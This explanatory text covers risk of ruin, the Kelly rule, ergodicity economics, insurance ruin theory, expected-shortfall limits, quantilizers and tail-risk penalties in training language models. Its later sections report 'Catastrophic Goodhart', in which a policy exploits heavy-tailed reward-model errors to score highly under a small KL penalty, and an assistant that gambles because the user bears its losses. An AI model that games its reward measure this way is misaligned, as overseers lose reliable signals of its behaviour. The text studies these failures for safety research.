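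A logarithm turns the product into a subtraction. If V is positive, ranking options by s × V is the same as ranking them by

ln V − (−ln s).

The subtracted term, −ln s, measures the risk of ruin, where s is the probability of survival. For small risks it is almost equal to the probability of ruin, 1 − s. For example, a 0.1% risk gives 0.0010005. Accepting a 1% chance of losing the whole future is therefore about as bad as giving up 1% of it for certain. Expected utility already sets this trade-off, so there is no separate risk weight to choose.

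The product fails when some outcomes are worse than zero. Ruin may itself do harm, for example when a bankrupt firm leaves debts that other people must pay. If that harm is H, the option is worth s × V − (1 − s) × H. With a 99% chance of survival, a future worth 100 and a harm of 10,000, the product is 99 but the true value is −1. The future may also be worse than ruin. V is then negative, so it has no logarithm, and the product rises as survival becomes less likely. Multipliers have the same sign fault, but here the ranking is correct if ending is better than continuing.

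### How small risks accumulate

A 0.1% chance of ruin is small for a single step but compounds over many. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of survival is 0.999^1,000, or 37%, so the chance of ruin is 63%. After 3,000 steps, the chance of ruin is 95%. In logarithmic form, each step adds about 0.001 to the risk term, so the total after 1,000 steps is about 1 and the chance of survival is about e^(−1).

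If the risk of ruin at each step is constant and above zero, ruin is certain eventually. Indefinite survival is possible only if the risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future steps is finite. For example, if the risk starts at 0.1% per step and declines gradually, halving every 100 steps, the total chance of ruin is about 13.5%, however long the process continues.

The expected loss from a risk of ruin also depends on how much future value is at stake. Suppose each step survived is worth one unit and the risk stays at 0.1% per step. The expected total is 999 units, and halving the risk about doubles it, to 1,999. One extra gamble with a 0.1% chance of ruin therefore lowers the expected total by about one unit at the start, but by almost nothing at the last step. A tail penalty applied to each step alone would not reflect this difference, but expected utility does, as long as V includes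 everything that would have followed.

### The Kelly rule

A gambler can avoid ruin by never staking everything. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to stake on a repeated favourable bet. Suppose the gambler stakes the same fraction f of current wealth each time and, with probability p, wins an amount equal to the stake.

1. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.
2. Over many bets, the average change in the logarithm of wealth settles at p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).
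3. This growth rate is highest when p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1.

With a 60% chance of winning, the best stake is 20% of wealth. The table shows what happens to a starting wealth of 1 after 100 such bets.

| Share staked each time | Mean wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 50.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

Staking everything gives by far the highest mean, but all of it comes from the one sequence in which the gambler wins every bet. The Kelly stake gives the highest median.

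*A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* notes that maximising the growth rate is equivalent to maximising logarithmic utility. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a gambler who follows this rule never accepts any chance of losing everything, but will accept a chance of losing nearly everything. At even odds with a 99% chance of winning, the gambler stakes 98% of their wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists such huge bets among the rule's bad properties, alongside good ones such as reaching large, distant goals in the least time.

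Adding a risk adjustment can make the rule too conservative. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides average logarithmic growth by its standard deviation. For the same 60% bet, this ratio is highest as the stake approaches zero, so the advice is not to bet at all.

### The ergodicity argument

A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel runs equals the average over time within a single run. The growth of wealth usually isn't ergodic, and the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators argue that a person making repeated bets should care about the single run, since that is the one she lives through.

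Suppose a fair coin multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so in the long run each gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the mean is 131 times the starting wealth, but a gambler who got 50 heads has about 0.5% of hers left, and only 14% of gamblers are ahead.

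*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) applies the same two growth rates to utility itself and concludes that expected utility can recommend a gamble that leaves nearly everyone who keeps playing it worse off. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) proposes optimising growth over time instead and claims that this resolves the fundamental problem of decision theory.

The gap between the two averages is another case of rare outcomes dominating a mean. More than half of the mean after 100 rounds comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000 attempts. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth already gives those runs little weight, and she rejects the gamble because it lowers her expected utility.

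*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* accepts this correspondence. It expresses the long-run growth rate as the expected rate of change of a transformation of wealth, so people who maximise growth behave as if that transformation were their utility function. The transformation is the logarithm when gains and losses multiply wealth, and wealth itself when they add or subtract fixed amounts. Peters and his collaborators thus derive the utility function from how wealth changes, whereas expected utility theory bases it on a person's attitude to risk.

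*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. This is some evidence that people adjust to how wealth grows, though other researchers have criticised the study. It does not show that everyone should do so.

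### The expected-utility reply

In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson rejected the belief that maximising the growth rate over a long sequence nearly maximises everyone's expected utility. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, reprinted in 2011, he conceded that a growth maximiser will almost certainly end up richer than he does if they play long enough, but he still preferred to follow his own tastes for risk.

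Someone with utility −1/W, where W is wealth, should stake about 10% of it on the 60% bet instead of the Kelly gambler's 20%, whether she expects to bet once or a thousand times. She will probably end up poorer than the Kelly gambler, but she keeps more in unlucky runs, and her utility function gives those runs enough weight to justify the lower stake. Samuelson had argued similarly in *Risk and Uncertainty* that a large gain may be virtually certain in a long series of favourable bets, but the improbable loss can be very great.

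Ross (1999) qualifies the objection by showing that accepting a long enough series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common. Depending on her utility function, a person can therefore refuse a single bet but accept a long series of such bets without violating expected utility theory.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares ergodicity economics with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem. An investor divides her wealth between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, she puts a fraction (μ − r) / σ² in the risky asset. To maximise expected utility with constant relative risk aversion γ, she divides that fraction by γ, so the answers agree only when γ is 1, the logarithmic case. If the risky asset is expected to return five percentage points more than the safe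 one and its volatility is 20%, an investor maximising growth would borrow to put 125% of her wealth in the risky asset, while an expected utility maximiser with γ = 5 would put in 25%.

Toda concedes that this disagreement will not trouble anyone who rejects expected utility. He objects instead that growth maximisation yields few testable predictions outside simple betting problems. He asks how much someone with an uncertain income should spend and invest over three periods of life if she follows it. Economists can already answer that question once they specify her utility.

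The growth argument applies less widely to catastrophes than its supporters suggest, because it relies on many repetitions and humanity can go extinct only once. If every option carries some chance of total loss, the expected logarithm of wealth is minus infinity for all of them, so the Kelly rule cannot rank them.

### Reserves against light and heavy tails

An insurer cannot choose the size of each loss, so it holds a reserve. In the ruin theory that Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér developed in the early twentieth century, claims arrive at random, premiums come in steadily, and ruin occurs when the reserve first falls below zero. How much protection a larger reserve gives depends on the tail of the claim-size distribution.

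Suppose the average claim is 1 and premiums exceed expected claims by 25%. If claims are light-tailed, there is normally a positive number R that keeps the average of e^(−R × reserve) constant over time. With a starting reserve of u, that average begins at e^(−Ru). The quantity exceeds 1 whenever the reserve is below zero, so the probability of ruin cannot be more than e^(−Ru). For exponentially distributed claims, R is 0.2 and the exact probability is

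0.8 × e^(−0.2u).

Every additional reserve of about 11.5 average claims makes ruin ten times less likely.

No such R exists for heavy-tailed claims, because the average of e^(RL) for a claim L is infinite for every positive R. With a Pareto law of index a above 1, the probability of ruin falls only as u^(1 − a) for a large reserve u. If a is 2 and the average claim is still 1, this probability is roughly 1/u. To reduce the probability of ruin to one in a million, the insurer with exponential claims needs a reserve of about 68 average claims, while the insurer with these Pareto claims needs about a million. If the index is 1 or less, the average claim is infinite, so no fixed premium rate can cover it and ruin is eventually certain.

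Heavy tails also change how ruin happens. Light-tailed claims usually exhaust a large reserve through a long run of bad luck, which gives the insurer time to raise premiums. Heavy-tailed claims usually exhaust it through one enormous loss. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is large, the most likely reason is one extreme value. For two Pareto losses with index 1 and a minimum of 1 that total more than 200, the larger makes up at least 90% of the total in about 97% of cases. For two exponential losses, this happens in 20% of cases, whatever the total.

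An insurer facing heavy tails therefore gains more by limiting its share of any single loss than by building up its reserve, though someone else then has to bear the rest of the loss.

### Agents that can run out of resources

The possibility of ruin changes the choices of even a risk-neutral agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies an agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Each reward raises or lowers the agent's budget, and the process stops if the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has left, so a reward of −100 counts as −10 when the budget is 10.

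The value of an action is the average of these limited rewards, plus the probability of surviving the round times the expected value of continuing. The second part is the survival product again, and it favours caution. The first favours gambling, because someone else bears any loss beyond the budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove which part prevails under certain conditions:

- With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
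- With a small budget, it picks the action most likely to keep it going, provided that the gain in survival is large enough compared with the reward it gives up and with how much future value varies. This condition is easier to meet when many rounds remain.
- With a small budget near the end, it picks the action with the best possible gains and ignores how bad the losses could be.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's remaining patience. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

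| Action | Possible rewards | True mean | Mean with one round left and a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for a user who bears the full loss. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to a million doesn't change this choice, because the assistant still loses only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the assistant's designer must instead reward outcomes that come from safer actions. They prove that such rewards can always prevent a given bad outcome if some other action shares no outcomes with the action that causes it.

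A tail penalty on the assistant's own reward doesn't help either, so the penalty has to use the user's full losses. With the budget at 10, the moderate and very detailed answers both have a 1% expected shortfall of 10, so a penalty on the assistant's reward lowers their scores equally. No risk weight makes the assistant choose the moderate answer, and above a weight of about 0.73 it switches to asking for more detail.

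The theorems assume known probabilities, a single resource and perfect planning. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a budget of $1 and a choice between a sure $1 and an even chance of gaining or losing $10. With three rounds to play, the reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) took the gamble when given room to reason, as the theory predicts. With ten rounds, all five models took the sure dollar. The team presents this as an illustration and makes no statistical claim.

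### Penalties and limits

A decision maker can set a limit L on tail risk instead of subtracting a term for it. They then choose the option with the highest expected utility among those whose expected shortfall is at most L.

The risk weight λ is then the rate at which the best available mean rises as the limit is relaxed. Suppose the highest mean available at a tail risk of r is 4 × √r. Under a limit of 4, the best mean is 8. Raising the limit to 5 increases the best mean by 0.94, to 8.94. The exact rate of gain at a risk of 4 is 1, so an analyst who maximises 4 × √r − λr with λ = 1 also chooses a risk of 4.

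Any option that is best under a penalty is also best under some limit on tail risk. If X has the highest J, an option Y with no more tail risk cannot have a higher mean, because Y would then have a higher J. X is therefore best under a limit equal to its own tail risk.

The reverse does not hold when the options have gaps between them. Consider three:

| Option | Mean | Tail risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
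| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 4 | 5 | 4 − 5λ |
| High | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |

A limit of 6 excludes the high option and selects the middle one. No risk weight λ selects the middle option, because it beats the low one only if λ is below 0.8 and the high one only if λ is above 1.2. As λ rises past 1, the choice switches directly from the high option to the low one.

If the options are divisible, the gap closes. Holding half of the low position and half of the high one gives a mean of 5 and, because expected shortfall is convex, a tail risk of at most 5, which is better than the middle option. Tossing a coin to choose between low and high is not a substitute, because it can leave the tail risk at 10. This happens if the high option's worst 2% of outcomes are all equally bad, since they then make up the worst 1% of the combined lottery.

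A hard limit ignores risk below the cap, so it would prefer the middle option to a guaranteed utility of 3.9. It also rejects any option just above the cap, however large the gain. Unlike a risk weight, a limit depends on where the zero of utility is set. Adding 100 to every outcome lowers each expected shortfall by 100, so a limit of 6 has to become −94 to rule out the same options.

When a loss has an infinite mean, a limit on expected shortfall rules out every option that exposes the chooser to any fraction of it. A limit on value at risk can allow some exposure, but it does not restrict how large the rarest losses can be. Some decision makers combine a limit with a penalty, so that risk below the limit still lowers an option's score.

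### Outbidding a finite penalty

A large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose an option gains G with probability 99.9% and otherwise loses a million. With a 1% tail and a risk weight of 0.1, its J is 1.089G − 11,000, so it ranks above a sure zero once G exceeds about 10,100. Even a rule based only on expected shortfall would accept it once G exceeded about 111,000, because the worst 1% of cases contains nine gains for every loss.

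An upper bound on utility limits the gains that can offset a tail-risk penalty. A large enough weight on the penalty then rules out any option that risks a specified disaster, provided the disaster is at least as probable as the tail the penalty measures. If utility has no upper bound, only a hard limit on risk can guarantee that the option is rejected however large the possible gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about a penalty commonly used to train language models. The developer rewards the model for good answers, but subtracts a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and an earlier version. KL divergence is the average, under the new probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. If rewards under the earlier version are heavy-tailed, there are distributions of answers with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence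 arbitrarily close to zero.

The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since each of these rewards exceeds t. As t grows, these rewards become so rare that the change produces almost no KL divergence. For example, suppose rewards follow a Pareto distribution with index 2 and a minimum of 1, and c is 10. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. With a threshold of a billion, the gain is the same and the divergence is about 0.0000002.

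If those extreme rewards come from errors in measuring the reward, the new policy can score very high without being any more useful. The danger is smaller with light-tailed rewards, because a small divergence then allows only a small change in the average reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the rewards from two open models they tested looked consistent with light tails. They note that a bounded reward prevents the problem.

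At the other extreme, a rule that permits no risk of catastrophe forbids almost everything. Driving to work has some chance of setting off events that end in catastrophe, and so does staying at home. A workable limit must allow some positive probability of catastrophe, and it should cover the whole series of choices, because small risks accumulate. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 choices, each choice can carry a risk of only about one in 100,000.

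### Worst-case averages

A limit on expected shortfall also protects against wrong probabilities. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases, equals the highest average loss possible if no case can be more than 1/q times as likely as estimated. The average loss is highest when the worst cases become 1/q times as likely, starting from the very worst, until their probabilities add up to one. This happens when exactly the worst fraction q has been included.

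For option B, the gamble on 12 or −1,000, a q of 1% allows the chance of disaster to rise from 0.1% to 10%, at which point the average loss equals B's expected shortfall of 89.2. If an option's expected shortfall is within the limit, its expected loss stays within the limit even when the analyst has underestimated the probability of disaster a hundredfold. The limit does not protect against a thousandfold error, or against a disaster to which the analyst assigned zero probability.

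Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, allow for disasters missing from the estimate. They suppose that the true and estimated chances of a loss above any given size differ by at most ε. If ε is smaller than q, the true expected shortfall is at most

(ε / q) × M + (1 − ε / q) × ES*,

where M is the largest possible loss and ES* is the estimated shortfall over the worst fraction q − ε. The formula assumes that an unnoticed probability of ε lies entirely on the worst possible loss.

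For option B with an ε of 0.1%, the bound is 190.4 if no loss can exceed 1,000, and about 100,090 if losses can reach a million. If there is no maximum loss, there is no finite bound. Reducing ε to 0.1% with 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million independent observations, according to the sampling formula that Pariente and Indelman use. With fewer than about 15,000 observations, ε is above 1%, and the bound on the 1% expected shortfall is the maximum loss, M.

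### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a similar cap on probabilities to design a cautious AI system. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and ranks them by estimated utility. It then picks an action at random from the top fraction q, with the actions keeping their relative probabilities from the base distribution.

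No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the harm c(a) of each action a is never negative, it follows that

expected harm = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of B(a) × c(a),

where Q(a) and B(a) are the action's probabilities under the quantilizer and the base. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, explains, the expected cost is at most 10 times the base cost when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%. By the worst-case result above, the base distribution's expected shortfall of harm gives an even tighter bound.

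Suppose one base action in 10,000 does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, so the average harm is 0.1. If the harmful actions all have high estimated utility, they make up 1% of the actions a 1% quantilizer chooses from, and its expected harm is 10. A maximiser might choose one of them every time, which would make its expected harm 1,000.

*when to use quantilization*, an essay on these guarantees, explains why penalising unusual actions is not equivalent to quantilizing. An agent that maximises utility minus such a penalty tends to settle on one action, which may carry all the hidden harm. When actions vary continuously, the expected harm of that action has no bound. Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer, and that no strategy with the same cap on probabilities achieves higher estimated utility.

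The cap also rules out the kind of policy used in Kwa and colleagues' proof. In the Pareto example, the policy made extreme rewards ten million times as likely while its KL divergence stayed tiny. If no probability can rise more than a hundredfold, the average reward can't exceed 20, the mean of the best 1% under the original distribution.

MIRI warns that quantilization depends heavily on the base distribution and does badly in repeated games. If a disaster requires ten harmful choices in a row, and a 10% quantilizer makes each choice separately, the disaster can become 10^10 times as likely. If the quantilizer instead chooses a complete plan once, the disaster can become at most ten times as likely, but the quantilizer then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

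The guarantee also assumes that the hidden effects of an action can only be harmful. According to the essay, if they can be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer has a lower bound on its value only if it imitates the base exactly. If losses have a known limit, even a maximiser has a guarantee, and it may do better than a quantilizer.

When the base policy's harm has an infinite mean, multiplying that mean by 10 or 100 leaves it infinite, so the bound doesn't limit expected harm. Capping the harm makes the bound finite but dependent on the cap. The limit on probabilities holds without a cap. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of doing more than a given amount of harm, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so, even when the mean harm is infinite.

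## Tail-risk penalties in training AI systems

A quantilizer limits how an AI system picks its actions. A developer can also build in caution earlier, by adding a tail-risk penalty to the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the system runs through many episodes, each ending with a total reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. The usual objective is the average total reward. A developer can replace it with the tail-penalised objective J, using reward in place of utility. The difference between reward and utility matters because a reward function is only a developer's attempt to measure how good an outcome is, and it can be wrong.

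### How a tail term enters training

Expected shortfall depends on the worst fraction q of episodes, and the boundary of that fraction moves as the system learns. A standard identity lets training find the boundary as it goes, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use it to train language models. For a reward X,

−ES(X) = the maximum over η of { η − (1/q) × E[max(η − X, 0)] }.

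Here η is a trial threshold, and max(η − X, 0) is how far an episode falls short of it. Option B gives 12 or, one time in a thousand, −1,000. With a 1% tail, the expression in braces is −91 at a threshold of 10, −89.2 at 12 and −287.2 at 14. The maximum is at 12, and it equals B's expected shortfall of 89.2 with the sign reversed.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes and record their rewards.
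2. Raise η if less than a fraction q of the rewards fall below it, and lower η if more do.
3. Score each episode at η − max(η − X, 0) / q.
4. Adjust the system so that episodes with high scores become more likely.

In option B, an ordinary episode scores 12 and a disaster scores −101,188, because dividing by q multiplies the shortfall by 100. J multiplies this score by the risk weight λ and adds the result to the reward. With λ at 0.1, the ordinary episode counts as 13.2 and the disaster as about −11,119, which average to the same J of 2.068 as before. A curved utility function, such as the one Forethought proposes for AI systems, needs no threshold, because each episode's utility depends only on its own reward.

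A pure tail objective gives all episodes above the threshold the same score, so the system learns nothing from the differences between them. The smaller q is, the fewer episodes it can learn from. If rewards are normally distributed, estimating the average of the worst 20% as precisely as the overall mean takes about 2.3 times as many episodes. For the worst 1%, it takes about 21 times as many. If losses have a tail index of 2 or less, their variance is infinite and the estimates converge even more slowly. About 94% of 64-episode batches from option B also contain no disaster.

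### Goals that no reward per step can express

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the rewards for each step, where a step's reward depends only on the current situation and action. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have shown that some risk-sensitive goals cannot take this form. J is one of them, as a variant of the warehouse problem shows.

Suppose the owner first chooses a site. On the hill, the chance of a storm is 10%, and on the coast a storm is certain. If a storm comes, she can protect the stock or gamble, with the same costs and odds as before. The hill then matches her original position before the forecast, and the coast matches it after a storm warning, so J takes the values already found:

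| Site | Protect in a storm | Gamble in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | −4 | −5.5 |
| Coast | −22 | −15 |

J ranks protecting above gambling on the hill but below it on the coast. No per-step reward can reproduce this ranking. Once the storm has arrived, the situation is the same at both sites, so protecting earns the same amount D more than gambling at each, where D may be negative. Over the whole episode, protecting therefore adds 0.1 × D on the hill and D on the coast. These have the same sign, so protecting cannot be better at one site and worse at the other.

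A trainer can avoid this problem by including the relevant history in the description of the situation, which here means recording the site. For expected shortfall in general, the running total of rewards is enough once the threshold η is fixed, because the system can then receive its whole score at the end. Language-model training often works this way already, since a reward model rates the finished text. But the right η depends on the system's overall behaviour, so training has to keep updating it.

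### Fine-tuning on the worst cases

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores the language model's text, and a KL penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2024) changes which texts the training uses. The method starts with complete batches, so that the model can learn from successes, then drops the best-scoring texts at a steady rate until only a chosen worst fraction remains.

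They tested the method on three tasks: finishing film reviews positively, continuing Wikipedia comments without toxicity, and continuing web text without toxicity. Automatic classifiers scored the results. The table gives average scores for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on the worst prompts in each dataset. Higher scores are better, except for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of positive text.

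| Training | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Web text | Perplexity (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 44.0 |
| Supervised, on good examples | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 | 44.3 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 | 47.4 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gains over ordinary RLHF were several times as large as the variation among three training runs. The gain of 0.72 on film reviews is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.37 for ordinary RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. A single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised the film-review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

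"Worst" here refers to the prompts, such as review openings with a sentiment score of −2.5 or lower. The figures are averages over these hard cases, so a rare, terrible continuation might barely change them. The classifier also does not measure whether a continuation makes sense. In one published sample, the opening describes a film as awful and its plot as stupid, and the risk-averse model's continuation describes the acting as fantastic.

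Chaudhary and colleagues report that the risk-averse model showed no loss of average reward and did better than ordinary RLHF across the whole range of prompts, though its perplexity was about 7% higher. Lowering the final fraction from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

This is surprising, because training on a tail objective cannot raise the average above its attainable maximum. Either ordinary RLHF had not reached its best average, or the risk-averse model had moved further from its starting point. In either case, some of the benefit may come from extra training on hard prompts, which a developer who cares only about the average would also want.

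Liu and colleagues train one model for many tail fractions, so that the user can choose how cautious it should be. They take the tail separately for each prompt, so it consists of the worst responses to that prompt. Their main tests used a model with only 70 million parameters. They trained it at tail fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it at fractions in between. For comparison, they used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate models, each for one fraction.

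The table shows the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses. Higher is better for every score. Safety is the negative of a harm score that covers 19 categories, sentiment is the probability that a review is positive, and toxicity is a probability with its sign flipped.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% / 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% / 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% / 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
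| None | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | −0.460 / −0.400 |
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 | −0.105 / −0.083 |

On the worst 80% of responses, the closest of these measures to an overall average, training on the worst 10% lowered the score only for sentiment, to 0.79 instead of 0.89. Even that loss is uncertain, because the standard deviation across five runs was about 0.25. Training on the worst 90% raised sentiment over most responses but left the worst fifth less positive than with no training. A tail penalty is meant to prevent that kind of decline, although these figures are just as noisy.

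The adjustable model needed about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a model trained for a single fraction. The single-fraction models won 52% to 56% of safety comparisons against the adjustable model, as judged by a separate language model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human evaluation and that there is no accepted method for choosing the tail fraction.

These tails cover a much larger share of outcomes than those in debates about catastrophe. The smallest fraction that Liu and colleagues trained on was 10%, so even small batches contain examples from the tail. Their sentiment and toxicity scores are probabilities, which cannot be heavy-tailed because they lie between 0 and 1.

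### Filtering responses after training

A developer can also control the tail without retraining the model. In the method of Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, the model generates several responses to each prompt, and a cheap automatic rater discards those above a cut-off. A bad outcome is a high human rating for a harm such as toxicity. Conformal methods use a labelled sample to choose the cut-off in a way that provides a statistical guarantee:

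1. People rate all the candidate responses to a sample of prompts.
2. For each possible cut-off, the developer finds the worst human rating among the surviving responses to each prompt and calculates the expected shortfall of those ratings.
3. She adds a margin for sampling error.
4. She chooses the loosest cut-off for which this upper bound meets her risk limit, provided that all stricter cut-offs meet it too.

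With, say, 95% confidence, the expected shortfall of the human ratings is then within the limit, whichever surviving response the system gives. This holds even if the automatic rater agrees poorly with people, though a poor rater makes the filter discard more good responses. If no response survives, the system declines to answer, which counts as no harm. Meeting the limit can therefore require refusals or extra sampling. Chen and colleagues warn that if the system is not allowed to decline, the extra sampling could grow without bound as the permitted risk approaches zero.

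The safety margin can be large when the tail is narrow. Suppose harm ratings run from 0 to 1, and the worst surviving response is close to 1 for 0.5% of prompts and close to 0 for the rest. The 1% expected shortfall is then about 0.5. Its 95% upper bound would typically be about 0.87 with 1,000 rated prompts and about 0.62 with 10,000. The developer would need roughly 13,500 rated prompts to show that the risk is below 0.6.

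The main theorem requires bounded ratings and a sample of prompts from the same population that the system will face. It holds in the limit of a large sample, although wider margins give guarantees for finite samples. A bounded scale is reasonable for toxicity, but it gives every harm at the top of the scale the same rating, however much damage each would do.

### Losses larger than any in the sample

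When the worst losses are too rare to appear in a sample, an analyst can use extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, to extrapolate from less severe losses. For most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a curve from a single family. If the losses follow a power law, the curve is also a power law, and its index determines how to extend it beyond the sample.

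If losses above a threshold v follow a Pareto law with tail index a, the logarithm of L/v has an average of 1/a. The Hill estimator is the average of those logarithms in the sample. If losses exceed v with probability q, the loss exceeded with a smaller probability p is

v × (q/p)^(1/a),

and the expected shortfall at that level is a / (a − 1) times as large.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 losses exceed 10, and the Hill estimate is 0.5, which implies a tail index of 2. The largest loss in such a sample is typically around 100. Extrapolating the fitted power law gives a one-in-a-million loss of 1,000 and an expected shortfall beyond it of 2,000. But the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05, so values of 0.4 and 0.6 are also plausible. They give shortfalls of about 660 and 6,280, an almost tenfold range even if the power law continues to hold far beyond the data.

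A trainer could replace the sample average in J with the extrapolated shortfall. All 100 large losses would then contribute to the penalty, instead of only the very few largest. But training changes the system's behaviour, which may change the tail, so the trainer has to keep estimating the tail index.

Extrapolation covers only larger losses of the same kind. A sample of toxic comments can help estimate how often a model will write something worse than anything in the sample, but not how likely the model is to help someone bring down a power grid, because that harm would arise in a different way. No training sample contains a civilisation-scale disaster, so the measured gains on toxicity and sentiment provide little evidence that tail penalties would prevent one. Simulated disasters could supply some examples, but only of the kinds that developers think of.

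### Subtracted terms that do not guard the tail

The KL penalty in RLHF is also a subtracted term, and developers use it to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. When those errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as the true value of a response plus an error. Suppose that under the original model, the chance of an error above t is t^(−a), with a above 1. A new policy can then exploit the errors as follows:

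1. It produces responses with errors above t with probability t^(−1/2), far more often than before.
2. Each of those errors exceeds t, so the average measured reward rises by at least about t^(−1/2) × t, or √t, which has no limit.
3. The KL divergence is approximately t^(−1/2) × ln(t^(−1/2) / t^(−a)), which equals (a − 1/2) × ln t / √t. It approaches zero because √t grows faster than ln t.

For a tail index of 2, the numbers are:

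| Error size t | New probability | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 200,000 | 0.0003 |

Increasing the weight on the KL penalty does not help, because a large enough t makes the penalty negligible at any fixed weight. If measured rewards were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.020 would allow their average to rise by at most 0.2.

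The probability t^(−1/2) works for power laws but not for every heavy tail. If the chance of an error above t falls as e^(−√t), the divergence approaches 1 instead of zero. The general proof therefore uses the smaller probability c/t, where c is the desired rise in reward.

The true value does not rise with the measured reward. If true value has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the original model cannot have a much higher average true value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The theorem shows only that training can leave the model no better than it was at the start. It does not address whether the high-error responses do serious harm.

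Subtracting the expected shortfall of the measured reward would not help either. The errors push responses to the top of the measured scale, while the penalty depends on the average of the worst 1%. That average hardly changes, so J rises almost as much as it would without the penalty. A quantilizer's cap on probabilities does block the exploit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's rewards on the chat text. The larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate of about 0.20, which would mean a tail index of 5 if the tail were a power law.

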